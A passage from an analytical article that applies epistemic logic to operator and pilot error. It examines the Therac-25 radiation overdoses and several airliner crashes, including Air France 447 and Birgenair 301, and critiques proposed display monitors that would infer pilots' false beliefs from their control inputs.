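The last step keeps the operator's reasoning within realistic limits. An operator who has the rules "if *p*, conclude *q*" and "if *q*, conclude *s*", and who reads *p* from the display, boundedly knows *q* but not *s*, because the conclusion of one rule cannot serve as the premise of another. K has no such limit, so if both rules hold in every run, an operator who knows *p* also knows *s*.

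Despite its name, bounded knowledge can be false. The operators at Three Mile Island correctly read *sent* from the lamp and applied the rule "if *sent*, conclude *closed*", so they boundedly knew that the valve was closed when it was open. Bounded knowledge can also be inconsistent, because two rules can have contradictory conclusions. It is closer to belief than to knowledge, but it lacks the consistency and introspection that KD45 guarantees. Moses and Shamo leave a proper treatment of belief to future work. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* extends the framework of runs and local states to changing beliefs and applies it to diagnosing faults.

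### Soundness and adequacy

Moses and Shamo ask whether an operator's bounded knowledge meets two criteria. It is sound if everything the operator reads from the display or concludes automatically is true at every moment of every run, and no rule ever leads from true premises to a false conclusion. It is adequate if it is sound and the operator also boundedly knows when the system's behaviour is unacceptable (*bad*), so that *bad* → K̂ *bad* holds at every moment. Without requiring soundness, an operator who always believed that something was wrong would meet the adequacy criterion.

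An operator's knowledge can be sound without being adequate. Moses and Shamo imagine a designer who, to cut costs, gives an aircraft only a "wheels up" indicator. When the indicator is off, the pilot knows that the wheels are not up, but can't tell whether they are still moving or locked down, as they must be for a safe landing.

The main theorem is that if an operator's bounded knowledge is sound, then K̂ *p* → K *p*. An operator who boundedly knows *p* would read the same facts and apply the same rules at any other moment when they had the same local state. Soundness makes those facts and rules true then too, so *p* is also true. Since *p* is true at every such moment, the operator knows *p* in the full sense.

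The theorem is most useful for showing what an operator cannot know from a display. If an engineer finds two moments at which the operator has the same local state, one acceptable and one bad, then K *bad* is false at the bad one, and no sound set of readings and rules can give K̂ *bad* there. The engineer has to change the design, because better training in reading that display will not help. This argument does not depend on a theory of how people reason, because K already represents what an operator with unlimited reasoning could know.

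Computers can check properties of this kind. *On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems* (2024) develops a method for systems with two observers, where the first tries to infer what the system is doing and the second tries to infer what the first knows. A machine monitoring its operator would be the second observer.

### The overdoses at Tyler

Moses and Shamo test their method on the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987. The case study concerns a fault behind two of these accidents, both at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs these two accidents in detail.

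The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment for each mode into the beam's path. On 21 March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription called for electrons, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key until she reached the bottom of the screen. The screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready", so she turned on the beam.

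By then the software had begun to set the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for edits throughout, but a programming error made it stop early. When the operator finished her correction within the eight seconds, the new mode appeared on the screen and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the routine that set the beam did not detect the change. The patient, whose prescribed dose was 180 rads, probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, and died five months later. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

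### Where the operator's knowledge fails

In this simplified model, the operator's local state records whether they have entered or modified the data, and whether the screen shows the machine as not ready, ready or treating. The machine's local state records whether it has data, whether it has registered a modification, and its own status. Moses and Shamo assume that the hardware works and compare two runs, here called Slow and Fast. In Slow, the machine processes the original data, the operator modifies it, and the machine processes the modification. In Fast, the operator modifies the data while the machine is still processing the original, and the machine does not register the change.

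| Moment | Operator's local state in both runs | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | Data modified, machine ready | Change processed | Change not processed |
| During treatment | Data modified, machine treating | Acceptable | Bad |

Soundness fails in Fast before treatment begins. The operator takes the screen to mean that the machine is ready to deliver the modified prescription, which is true in Slow but false in Fast. Adequacy fails in Fast during treatment, when the operator has the same local state as in Slow and so cannot know that anything is wrong. The theorem implies that no operator of this machine, as modelled, could have adequate knowledge.

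Where soundness fails depends on how the modeller interprets "ready". If it means only that the machine displays a ready message, the operator's reading is true in both runs, and the mistake lies in the rule "if the machine displays ready, conclude that it has processed the change". This resembles the mistaken rule about the lamp at Three Mile Island. An operator who gave up the rule could have sound knowledge but still could not recognise the bad state. Moses and Shamo's proof shows only that no account of the operator's knowledge is adequate for this design. Their claim that no account is sound goes too far, because an account in which the operator concludes nothing would be sound.

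The paper's definition of *bad* also needs a correction. It covers any case where the machine treats without having processed modified data, which includes ordinary treatments in which nobody modified anything. The definition should add that the operator modified the data. The proof still works, because the operator modifies the data in both runs.

A more serious question is whether the operator's local state should include time, which the model leaves out. After the second accident, Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault, and they found that it depended on how fast she typed. If the local state recorded time, Fast and Slow might look different to the operator, and someone who understood the software completely could perhaps tell them apart. The proof would then fail, even though no real operator knew that speed mattered. Moses recommends including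 in the local state whatever information an agent may use when deciding what to do. By that standard the omission is reasonable, but the impossibility result then depends partly on a judgement about what information operators may use.

The model's runs end when treatment begins, but the real screen also changed after the beam came on. At Tyler the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a delivered dose of 6 units of radiation out of 202. The reading was low because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors. The hospital's manuals did not explain the message. According to a company technician, it meant that the dose was either too high or too low. Such interruptions were common, and the operator pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did, and the machine fired again. An operator involved in one of the Therac-25 overdoses later testified that her training had led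 her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. Anyone who believed this had two false rules in their mental model, one about "ready" and one about what a pause could mean.

### Deriving and checking a repair

Comparing Fast and Slow shows what the display lacks: something that differs between them. Moses and Shamo suggest an indicator that turns red when the operator modifies the data and stays red until the machine has processed the change. They promise a formal proof that the new design is satisfactory, but their appendix argues the point only informally. The missing steps are short, if the indicator stays visible during treatment:

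1. The indicator is red exactly when the operator has modified the data and the machine has not processed the change.
2. The operator's mental model gains the rule "if the indicator is red and the machine is treating, conclude *bad*". With the corrected definition of *bad*, this rule is true in every run.
3. In every bad state the display shows both facts, so the operator boundedly knows *bad*.
4. The machine now displays "ready" only after processing any change, so the operator's original reading of that word is true as well.

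The operator's knowledge is therefore both sound and adequate. Moses and Shamo also suggest that a modification could disable the machine until it has processed the new data. This would instead remove the bad runs from R, leaving the operator nothing to detect. The manufacturer's final plan, issued in July 1987, used both approaches. It gave operators a visible signal of the turntable's position and added hardware to block the beam when the turntable was in the wrong place and to shut the beam off after a single excessive pulse.

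Either kind of repair depends on the list of runs being complete. On 17 January 1987 a patient in Yakima, Washington, received an overdose because of a different programming error. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter returned to zero, which happened on every 256th pass. The screen displayed "beam ready" while the turntable was in a position meant only for lining up the patient. Moses and Shamo's indicator would not have turned red, because nobody had modified the data. An engineer could expose the problem by adding the Yakima run to R, but would first have to think of that run.

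Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue" in the Therac-25 accidents and put more weight on the decision to rely on software for safety. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault, but its protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the fault only blew fuses. The logical analysis still correctly identifies what the operator could not have known, but this evidence suggests that giving the operator more information is often not the best remedy.

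### Attention and time

Moses and Shamo assume that operators see everything on the display and understand it. If an operator cannot know something even under this assumption, a less attentive operator could not know it either. But a finding that a design is adequate may be wrong if the operator misses something or the equipment fails. The treatment room at Tyler had a camera and an intercom, but on 21 March the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. An analysis of the room as designed would have wrongly assumed that the operator could see and hear what was happening inside.

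An operator's attention also varies when the equipment works. Wang and Pinto describe research in which people missed more of an automated system's failures as the system became more reliable. They also list misinterpreting an interface as a recognised cause of mode confusion. An indicator that turned red after every edit and almost always cleared within seconds might be easy to ignore.

In *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) drop the assumption that the operator is careful. They start from a description of the correct procedure and automatically generate versions in which the operator omits steps, jumps ahead, repeats steps or adds new ones. A program called a model checker then searches every state the system can reach for violations of safety requirements. When they applied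 the method to a radiation therapy machine, they found a potential problem caused by an operator's error and a design change that prevented it. The method can therefore find dangers in a machine whose display is adequate in Moses and Shamo's sense.

Moses and Shamo also assume that operators draw all their conclusions the moment the display changes, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In the Tyler accidents, the bad state began when the beam came on, and the overdose was over in less than a second. A display that showed the error as the beam came on would satisfy the definition of adequacy, but even an operator who understood it instantly could not have pressed a key in time. A criterion for preventing accidents would have to apply to an earlier state and allow time for reading, thinking and acting.

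A theorem of Moses's helps identify that state. Suppose an agent may perform an action only when some condition holds, and the agent's local state determines whether they perform it. Then, whenever they act, they must know that the condition holds. Otherwise they would be in the same local state at some moment when the condition was false, and would act then too. For example, a cash machine that may pay only customers with good credit has to refuse everyone when it loses contact with the bank. Likewise, an operator who may start treatment only after the machine has processed every change must know that it has done so before pressing the key. On the Therac-25, as modelled, any procedure based on the display that allowed treatment in Slow would also allow it in Fast.

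This analysis does not show what a particular operator believes. In Fast, before treatment, one operator might be certain that the machine had processed the change, while another, who had heard about the accidents at Tyler, might distrust the screen. Neither would know that the machine had processed the change, but only the first would have a false belief. A machine could still use the analysis to warn both operators, because it would only need to establish that they could not know that the change had been processed.

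To give such a warning, the machine would have to detect the state. The Therac-25's memory contained both the corrected mode and the settings for the old one, so in Moses's sense the machine "knew" about the mismatch, just as the switch "knows" that the lamp is shining. But Leveson and Turner found no sign that the software ever compared the two. Even if it had, it would have needed evidence about the operator to tell whether they were certain or suspicious. The most obvious evidence is the operator's next action, because an operator who distrusted the screen would be less likely to start the beam.

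## Inferring a pilot's belief from a control input

Pilots rarely do things they believe will endanger the aircraft. If a computer could rely on this, it could infer a pilot's beliefs from control inputs. When an input is safe only under certain conditions, the computer would infer that the pilot believes those conditions hold. If they do not hold, the belief is false. Seth Ahrenbach built two logics around this idea.

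### From ASL to DASL

Ahrenbach introduced Agent Safety Logic (ASL) in a master's thesis, *Formal analysis of pilot error using agent safety logic*, and developed it further with Alwyn Goodloe. Besides K and B, ASL has an operator S. The formula χ S α means roughly that condition χ is true and makes action α safe. The main axiom, which Ahrenbach and Goodloe call basic pilot safety, is α → B(χ S α), so a pilot who performs α believes χ. Because ASL also contains B *p* → B K *p*, the pilot believes that they know χ.

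One of their examples is Air India flight 855. The captain's attitude indicator, which shows whether an aircraft is banking, wrongly showed a bank to the right. The captain banked steeply to the left, and the aircraft crashed. In the logic, α is the steep left bank and χ is the statement that all the attitude indicators show a steep right bank. The logic implies that the captain believed χ, which was false because only one indicator showed it. But as Alves and colleagues point out, no axiom connects χ to α, so the proof would work with any other false statement in place of χ.

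Dynamic Agent Safety Logic (DASL) gives each action its own safety condition. It extends dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), which models how events change what people know and believe.

### Possible actions and safe actions

DASL's formulas start from simple statements such as "the aircraft is in normal mode". They combine these using "not", "and", K and B, with a separate K and B for each person, and two operators for actions:

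- [*a*] φ means that φ is true after the pilot performs action *a*.
- [*a*, S] φ means that φ is true after the pilot performs *a* safely.

Each has a counterpart in angle brackets. The formula ⟨*a*⟩ φ is short for ¬[*a*] ¬φ and means that *a* can happen and φ can be true afterwards as a result. ⟨*a*, S⟩ φ means the same for a safe performance of *a*.

The full notation also names the person acting and an action structure, which is a set of actions with arrows showing which of them each person cannot tell apart. In Ahrenbach's example, one person reads a slip of paper naming the winner of an Oscar while another watches. The reader's arrow leads only to the action of reading the name actually on the slip, while the watcher's arrows lead to one action for each nominee. Each new possible world pairs an old world with an action that was possible there. An arrow connects two of these pairs if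 their old worlds were connected by an arrow and their actions were too. The reader now knows who won, and the watcher still does not.

Two functions assign preconditions to each action. The ordinary precondition, pre(*a*), must be true for *a* to be possible, and the safety precondition, preₛ(*a*), which is meant to be stricter, must be true for *a* to be safe. For example, a pilot can lower the landing gear whenever the mechanism works, but can do so safely only below a certain speed. To apply the logic to a real aircraft, someone would have to go through the flight safety manual and write both preconditions for every input.

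Belief in DASL obeys KD45, and all three links between knowledge and belief apply. Knowledge obeys only axioms K and T, so DASL assumes neither kind of introspection for it. Two more axioms concern actions:

- SP: [*a*] φ → [*a*, S] φ. Whatever is bound to be true after an action is also bound to be true after a safe performance of it.
- PR: ⟨*a*⟩ φ → B ⟨*a*, S⟩ φ. A pilot performs an action only if they believe that they are performing it safely.

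### What the axiom PR should mean

The inference from action to belief depends entirely on PR, which has three faults as written. First, it is too general. Let φ be "the aircraft is stalling". If pulling the nose up will cause a stall, PR implies that the pilot believes they can pull the nose up safely and be in a stall afterwards. The inference needs only the case in which φ is trivially true, which requires no assumption about what the pilot expects to happen.

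Second, Ahrenbach reads ⟨*a*⟩ *true* as meaning that the pilot performs *a*, but by the definitions it means only that *a* is possible. PR would then imply that pilots believe every input available to them is safe, including those they never make. The simplest repair is to add to pre(*a*) the condition that the pilot makes the input.

The third fault is in Ahrenbach's proof that the axioms are sound, meaning that they are true in every model whose arrows meet certain conditions. The condition given for PR does not guarantee that PR is true. A model with a single world, in which the pilot performs an unsafe action and knows that it is unsafe, meets all the stated conditions but makes PR false. The condition should be that if a pilot performs *a* in a world, preₛ(*a*) is true in every world that the pilot's belief arrows reach from there.

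With these repairs, PR becomes a simple principle: if the pilot performs *a*, then B preₛ(*a*). The results below need nothing more from it.

### From an unsafe input to a false belief

Let *p* be the safety precondition of an action. Suppose that *p* is false and the pilot performs the action anyway.

1. ¬*p*, from the state of the aircraft.
2. The pilot performs the action, from the control input.
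3. B *p*, from line 2 and PR.
4. ¬K *p*, from line 1, because people can know only what is true (axiom T).
5. B K *p*, from line 3 and the axiom B *p* → B K *p*.
6. ¬B ¬K *p*, from line 5, because axiom D rules out contradictory beliefs.
7. ¬K ¬K *p*, from line 6, because people believe what they know.

Lines 1 and 3 together give B *p* ∧ ¬*p*, meaning that the pilot believes *p* and *p* is false. To derive this, the computer needs only a record of the pilot's input, a correct reading of the aircraft's state, and PR.

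Ahrenbach puts more weight on lines 4 and 7, which together are ¬K *p* ∧ ¬K ¬K *p*, or unrecognised ignorance. Wang and Pinto call this increasingly common in aviation. Ahrenbach also describes the pilot as "unaware" of the missing information, but in line 3 the pilot has a definite opinion about *p*.

### Air France 447

Ahrenbach's main case study is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. All 228 people on board died. The French air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012.

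The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The copilot in the right-hand seat took manual control. The aircraft was rolling right, and he moved his sidestick left and also pulled it back, which raised the nose. Within seconds the airspeed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

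The loss of reliable airspeeds also changed how the aircraft responded to its controls. On an A330, computers move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's sidestick, following rules called a control law. In normal law, the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the measured airspeeds became inconsistent, the computers switched to a version of alternate law, which lacks this protection and provides only a stall warning.

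Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" and then mentioned alternate law. He asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously, and he applied maximum thrust and raised the nose again. The warning at one point sounded for 54 seconds without a break, and neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall at about 10,000 feet per minute. The captain returned at about 2:11:42 but did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

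### The accident in the logic

Ahrenbach models the first moments of the emergency. The logic has no numbers, so the model sorts instrument readings into ranges such as "cruising" and "very slow". The pilot's input is a hard nose-up command.

| | Actual configuration | Safety precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Control law | Alternate 2 | Normal |
| Left airspeed | Very slow | Cruising |
| Standby airspeed | Very slow | Cruising |
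| Right airspeed | Cruising | Cruising |

The safety precondition is false, and the pilot made the input. The derivation therefore implies that he believed the aircraft was in normal law and that all three instruments showed a cruising speed.

The BEA's findings support the entries for the control law and for the left and standby instruments. The flight recorder did not store readings from the right-hand instrument, which was in front of the pilot flying, so Ahrenbach assumes that they were correct. But the BEA concluded that this instrument began to fail no later than 2:10:07 and was wrong for up to 61 seconds. Correcting its entry does not affect the derivation, because the other entries are enough to make the safety precondition false.

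The belief about the airspeeds is harder to defend. The BEA found that both copilots called out the loss of airspeed information at almost the same time, about ten seconds into the emergency. The pilot flying said they did not have a good display of speed. After that, he cannot have believed that all three instruments showed a cruising speed, yet he kept making nose-up inputs. The model would fit the evidence better if the safety precondition mentioned only normal law, because normal law prevents a stall.

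Ahrenbach considers the pilot's mistaken belief that the aircraft was in normal law "the only explanation" for the nose-up commands. The BEA lists several others. The first inputs may have come from surprise, or from an attempt to regain about 300 feet that the altitude display wrongly showed as lost. The later ones may reflect the pilot's earlier wish to climb, his preoccupation with keeping the wings level or an overload of information. He may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, or he may have been following the flight director, crossbars on the display that show the pilot which way to steer. The BEA does think he may not have been fully aware of the change of law and may have believed the aircraft could not stall. So the belief Ahrenbach infers is plausible, but the investigators did not establish it.

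The model also has an internal problem because Ahrenbach makes the whole actual configuration the ordinary precondition of the input. The input is therefore possible only in alternate law but safe only in normal law. No world meets both conditions, so nobody could ever perform this action safely. By the original form of PR, the pilot would then believe something impossible, which axiom D forbids. The ordinary precondition should contain only what the input requires, such as a working sidestick and a pilot who moves it. The proof can then include the actual configuration separately, as a fact about the aircraft.

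### Copa 201 and Asiana 214

The same seven lines apply to two other accidents, with a different *p* in each. Copa Airlines flight 201 left Panama City for Cali in June 1992. According to Ahrenbach, faulty wiring made the captain's attitude indicator show a bank to the left. The captain rolled the aircraft 80 degrees to the right, and it dived into the jungle, killing everyone on board. A backup indicator was working correctly. Investigators thought the captain had meant to switch the captain's display to the backup's readings but, because of outdated training, used a switch that sent the faulty readings to the copilot instead.

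In the model, *p* is the statement that the backup indicator also shows a left bank. The derivation implies that the captain believed *p*. The story about the switch makes this credible, because a captain who thought the display now showed the backup's readings would have taken the two instruments to agree.

The second accident is Asiana Airlines flight 214, which struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of its 291 passengers died. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary of the official US investigation, the trouble began when the aircraft was too high on approach. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that unexpectedly made the aircraft climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to maintain speed, into a mode called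 HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots watching noticed. The aircraft became too slow and too low, and the crew began to abort the landing only when it was below 100 feet, which was too late.

Here *p* is "the autothrottle is on". Ahrenbach intends to model the moment when the pilot pitched the nose down, but the input in the formal version is a hard reduction in thrust, with the autothrottle already off and the airspeed very low. According to the NTSB, the thrust reduction disabled the autothrottle's speed control. Just before that input, the pilot's belief that the autothrottle was working would have been true, so line 1 of the derivation would fail. The model's low airspeed is also wrong for that moment, because the aircraft did not slow to its proper approach speed of 137 knots until later, at 500 feet. The example works if the input is the nose-down command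 that followed, *p* is "the autothrottle is controlling the airspeed", and the model leaves out the low airspeed.

With that change, the conclusion has independent support. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Asiana told investigators its pilots had believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough to land safely. The airline had an interest in this account, since it also blamed the aircraft's design. But the NTSB also found that the pilot had disabled the speed control unintentionally, and that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the system inadequately. The pilot may therefore have misunderstood how the autothrottle worked, as well as having a false belief about its current mode. The derivation identifies only the belief about the mode, because the safety precondition applies to the mode.

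### Two safety properties

Ahrenbach proposes two properties that a cockpit should maintain. In both, *p* is the safety precondition of an action.

- Safety Negative Introspection (SNI): ¬*p* → K ¬K *p*. If the safety precondition is false, the pilot knows that they do not know it to be true.
- Unsafety Delivery (UD): ¬*p* → K ¬*p*. If the safety precondition is false, the pilot knows that it is false.

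UD implies SNI. Ahrenbach's proof goes by way of belief, but a shorter one needs only necessitation and the two axioms for knowledge, K and T:

1. K *p* → *p*, by axiom T, so ¬*p* → ¬K *p*.
2. This is a logical truth, so the pilot knows it: K(¬*p* → ¬K *p*).
3. By axiom K, K ¬*p* → K ¬K *p*.
4. If *p* is false, UD gives K ¬*p*, and line 3 then gives K ¬K *p*, as SNI requires.

A model with two worlds shows that the converse fails. In world *u*, *p* is false, and in world *v* it is true. The actual world is *u*, but knowledge arrows run from each world to both, so the pilot cannot tell which one is actual. K *p* is false in both worlds because each has an arrow to *u*, where *p* is false. The pilot therefore knows that they do not know *p*, and SNI holds. But *u* also has an arrow to *v*, where *p* is true, so the pilot does not know that *p* is false, and UD fails. This describes a pilot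 who has noticed that the airspeeds disagree and is unsure which control law is active.

A pilot who performs an unsafe action violates both properties. Line 7 of the derivation contradicts SNI, and because UD implies SNI, UD fails too.

In DASL, SNI fails exactly when *p* is false and the pilot believes it. This is because B *p* is equivalent to ¬K ¬K *p*, as in Stalnaker's logic, even though DASL has no introspection axioms for knowledge. The equivalence requires that pilots who do not believe *p* know that they do not, which DASL's other axioms imply. If a pilot does not believe *p*, then by axiom 5 for belief they believe ¬B *p*, and so they know that they believe ¬B *p*. In KD45 such a belief is always correct, which gives K ¬B *p* and therefore K ¬K *p*. Ahrenbach attributes these accidents to a lack of negative introspection, and Alves and colleagues, writing about ASL, prefer to attribute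 them to false beliefs, but in DASL these are the same condition.

Ahrenbach points out that a pilot who knows that *p* is false will not perform the action. SNI is also enough to guarantee this, because a pilot who knows that they do not know *p* does not believe *p*, and so by PR does not act. A warning system would therefore only have to make the pilot doubt that the input was safe, without proving that it was dangerous. This is useful when the sensors disagree, although a pilot in doubt still has to fly the aircraft.

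### The proposed monitor

Ahrenbach's intended application is a monitor that runs during the flight. It would work in four steps:

1. Read the pilot's control input and the aircraft's current configuration.
2. Check whether the input's safety precondition is true.
3. If it is false, infer which instrument readings the pilot is unaware of.
4. Temporarily dim or remove information that is not critical to safety, until the pilot corrects the input.

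The monitor dims displays because another alarm might only add to the pilot's overload. In 2017 Ahrenbach wrote that a prototype was being built, but there appears to be no later account of a finished prototype or of any test with pilots. The thesis that introduced ASL had already described its remedy as "not fully explored". Whether the monitor would help pilots is therefore unknown, but the record of Air France 447 gives some idea of the conditions it would have faced.

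Some of that record favours the proposal. The computers had switched to alternate law because the airspeeds were inconsistent, but no message told the crew so explicitly. Instead, the copilots received messages about the consequences, including a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thought might have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. A monitor could have highlighted the change of law, and could have detected it with certainty because the computers had made the change. Dimming might also have removed a misleading cue from the flight director, whose crossbars reappeared shortly before the long stall warning and indicated that the nose should be slightly higher. The airline's procedure for unreliable airspeed recommended switching the crossbars off, but the crew never began the procedure. The monitor would have dimmed them only if its designers had classed them as unimportant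 in that situation.

Much of the overload, though, came from sound, which dimming a screen would not have stopped. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning.

Ahrenbach also suggests extending the analysis to two pilots. If they make conflicting inputs, the computer could infer that neither is aware of what the other is doing. This would matter on an A330, where, according to the BEA, one pilot cannot easily see the other's sidestick movements. The inference would need a safety precondition such as "the other pilot is not making an input". Even with that precondition, the inference could be out of date within seconds. When both copilots of Air France 447 moved their sticks at the same time, about 40 seconds before the crash, the pilot flying told the other to take the controls.

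The rule for restoring the displays is another weakness. Ahrenbach treats a corrected input as a sign that the pilot has become aware of the critical information. The logic implies that a pilot who knows of the danger will not make the unsafe input, but it does not imply that a pilot who stops making it knows of the danger. After the other copilot asked him to descend, the pilot flying reduced the aircraft's pitch from more than 10 degrees to about 6. A monitor might have taken this as a correction and restored the displays, but within seconds he was raising the nose again.

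The A330's stall warning shows the harm a badly chosen stopping rule can do. The system discarded its measurements of the wing's angle to the airflow whenever the measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, which stopped the warning. During the fall, lowering the nose was the right response, but it made the measurements valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. A monitor that changed the display in response to the pilot's inputs could likewise encourage the wrong input if it relied on faulty sensors.

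## Does an unsafe action reveal a false belief?

Ahrenbach's monitor would attribute a false belief to a pilot whenever the pilot made an input whose safety precondition was false. That diagnosis rests on four premises:

1. The monitor has correctly identified the person's action.
2. The safety precondition listed for the action is correct and complete.
3. The precondition is in fact false.
4. The person performs the action only if they believe it is safe.

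Ahrenbach and Goodloe applied ASL to four accidents, and the records of one, Birgenair flight 301, bear on every premise. The flight, a Boeing 757 bound for Frankfurt, crashed into the sea on 6 February 1996, about five minutes after leaving Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic. All 189 people on board died. The JIAA's official report, *Final Aviation Accident Report Birgenair Flight ALW-301*, traces the trouble to a blocked pitot tube, a probe that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. The blocked tube supplied the captain's airspeed indicator, which showed nothing during the takeoff run. As the aircraft climbed, the outside pressure fell relative to the pressure trapped in the tube, so the indicator began to show a speed, which kept rising. The first officer's indicator appears to have worked normally.

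### Identifying the action

A computer that records every movement of the controls can still miss the relevant human action. On Birgenair 301, no pilot commanded the steep climb that led to the stall. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 757-200*, the autopilot used the captain's faulty airspeed reading and kept raising the nose to slow the aircraft. A monitor that read only the pilots' control columns would have found nothing unsafe in that climb. The relevant human action was the captain's order to engage the autopilot at 3,500 feet, 105 seconds before the stall warning began.

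Slips are another problem, as when the operator at Tyler typed "x" for X-rays but meant to type the letter for electrons. If her action was typing "x", it did not come from a belief that X-rays were right for the patient. If her action was what she meant to do, a monitor that read the keyboard would have misidentified it.

### Listing the precondition

Ahrenbach would take safety preconditions from flight manuals, but manuals can omit important ones. The 757 already had a computer that displayed two messages, "MACH/SPD TRIM" and "RUDDER RATIO", when the two pilots' airspeed readings differed by 10 knots for five seconds. The crew of Birgenair 301 saw both messages at about 4,700 feet. But according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), Boeing's manual said that the first message required no action and the second meant mainly that pilots should avoid abrupt use of the rudder. It did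 not explain that the two together indicated a false airspeed. An engineer working from that manual would have had no reason to make the absence of these messages a precondition for using the autopilot safely.

If the list omits a condition, the monitor stays silent during an unsafe action. If it includes an unnecessary one, the monitor attributes beliefs that the pilot did not need to hold, as with the airspeed readings in the model of Air France 447.

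### Checking that the precondition is false

Suppose a monitor on Birgenair 301 had used the captain's airspeed reading. When the overspeed warning sounded, the monitor would have recorded about 350 knots, although the aircraft's ground speed was only 199 knots. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it increases speed, so the monitor would have classed it as unsafe. It would then have concluded that any pilot who lowered the nose falsely believed the aircraft was slow, when that belief would have been true.

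Comparing several sources helps only if they are independent. Aeroperu flight 603, another 757, crashed into the sea off Lima on 2 October 1996, killing all 70 people on board. The journalist Ramon Lopez reported that the wreckage had tape over three of its static ports, the openings through which an aircraft senses outside air pressure. Both altitude and airspeed readings depend on that pressure. A controller read out the aircraft's altitude from the tower's radar, but Ladkin (1996) explains that the radar got this figure from the aircraft's own transponder, which relied on the same static ports. A monitor that checked the altimeter against the tower's figure would have been comparing two readings from the same source.

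Birgenair 301 did have an independent source. Its stall warning depended on the angle at which the air met the wing, so the blocked tube did not affect the warning. The FAA reports that the crew seemed not to know this. Like the crew, a monitor would need a correct model of which instruments share a source.

### Acting without believing that the action is safe

The takeoff of Birgenair 301 is a counterexample to the fourth premise. Standard procedure was to abandon the takeoff if anything unusual happened by 80 knots. When the first officer called out that speed, the captain replied "Checked", and two seconds later said that his own airspeed indicator was not working. He asked whether the first officer's was working, told him to call out the remaining speeds, and continued the takeoff. Nine seconds after the captain first mentioned the fault, the first officer called V1, the highest speed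 from which a crew can safely stop on the runway. The JIAA calculated that the aircraft could have stopped from 80 knots in 2,280 feet, on a runway more than 10,000 feet long.

Let *p* be "both pilots' airspeed indicators are working", which the procedure effectively required. The captain continued the takeoff, so PR implies B *p*. But he had just said his indicator was not working, so he believed ¬*p*, and under axiom D he cannot believe both. The episode also contradicts Ahrenbach's conclusion that a pilot will not perform an action if he knows that one of its safety preconditions is false.

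Other inputs are tests. When the overspeed warning sounded, the captain dismissed it and ordered the crew to cut its power at the circuit breaker, adding "we will see". The relief captain had earlier offered to reset a circuit breaker "to understand the reason". People who try something to find out what is wrong are usually uncertain, but under PR the monitor would treat them as certain and so misdiagnose a supervisor who was sensibly investigating a fault.

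A pilot may also act on an order rather than on a belief about the aircraft. Whoever pulled the circuit breaker on Birgenair 301 may have agreed that the warning was false, or may have just obeyed the captain. In an emergency, a pilot may knowingly take an unsafe action because every option looks dangerous. Defenders of PR could define "safe" as the safest option available, but the precondition would then depend on the pilot's other options, so an engineer could not write it down in advance for each input.

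These exceptions may be rare among all inputs but common among unsafe ones. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots make 10,000 inputs, of which 20 are unsafe. They believe 10 of these are safe and know the other 10 are unsafe. The fourth premise is then true of 99.9% of all inputs. But the monitor diagnoses a false belief only when an input is unsafe, so 10 of its 20 diagnoses are wrong. Evidence that pilots normally act on their beliefs would therefore not show that the diagnosis is reliable.

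### Believing "safe" and believing the precondition

Even when the fourth premise is true, it is not enough to infer B *p*. Let *safe* be "this action is safe", and let *p* be the listed precondition. If a person acts only when they believe the action is safe, the monitor can infer B(*safe*) from the action. To infer B *p*, it also needs B(*safe* → *p*), the belief that the action is safe only if *p* is true. Axiom K for belief then gives B *p*. PR omits this step and attributes belief in the listed precondition directly to the pilot, which assumes that the pilot's mental model includes every condition on the list.

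The captain may instead have thought that one working airspeed indicator was enough for a safe takeoff, and so believed both *safe* and ¬*p*. He would then have been right about his instruments but mistaken about what a safe takeoff requires.

Air France 447 raises the same difficulty. Alves and colleagues consider it unclear whether the pilot flying was unaware that the aircraft was in alternate law, or knew this but not that alternate law removes stall protection. If the listed precondition is "the aircraft is in normal law", DASL gives the right diagnosis in the first case and the wrong one in the second. If the precondition is "stall protection is active", the diagnosis is right in both cases but does not identify the source of the error. Telling the pilot that the control law had changed would help only in the first case.

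If an action is unsafe and the person believes it is safe, that belief is false. Working out which belief about the machine led to it requires knowing the person's mental model. An unsafe action is therefore better evidence of a false belief about safety than of a false belief about any particular condition.

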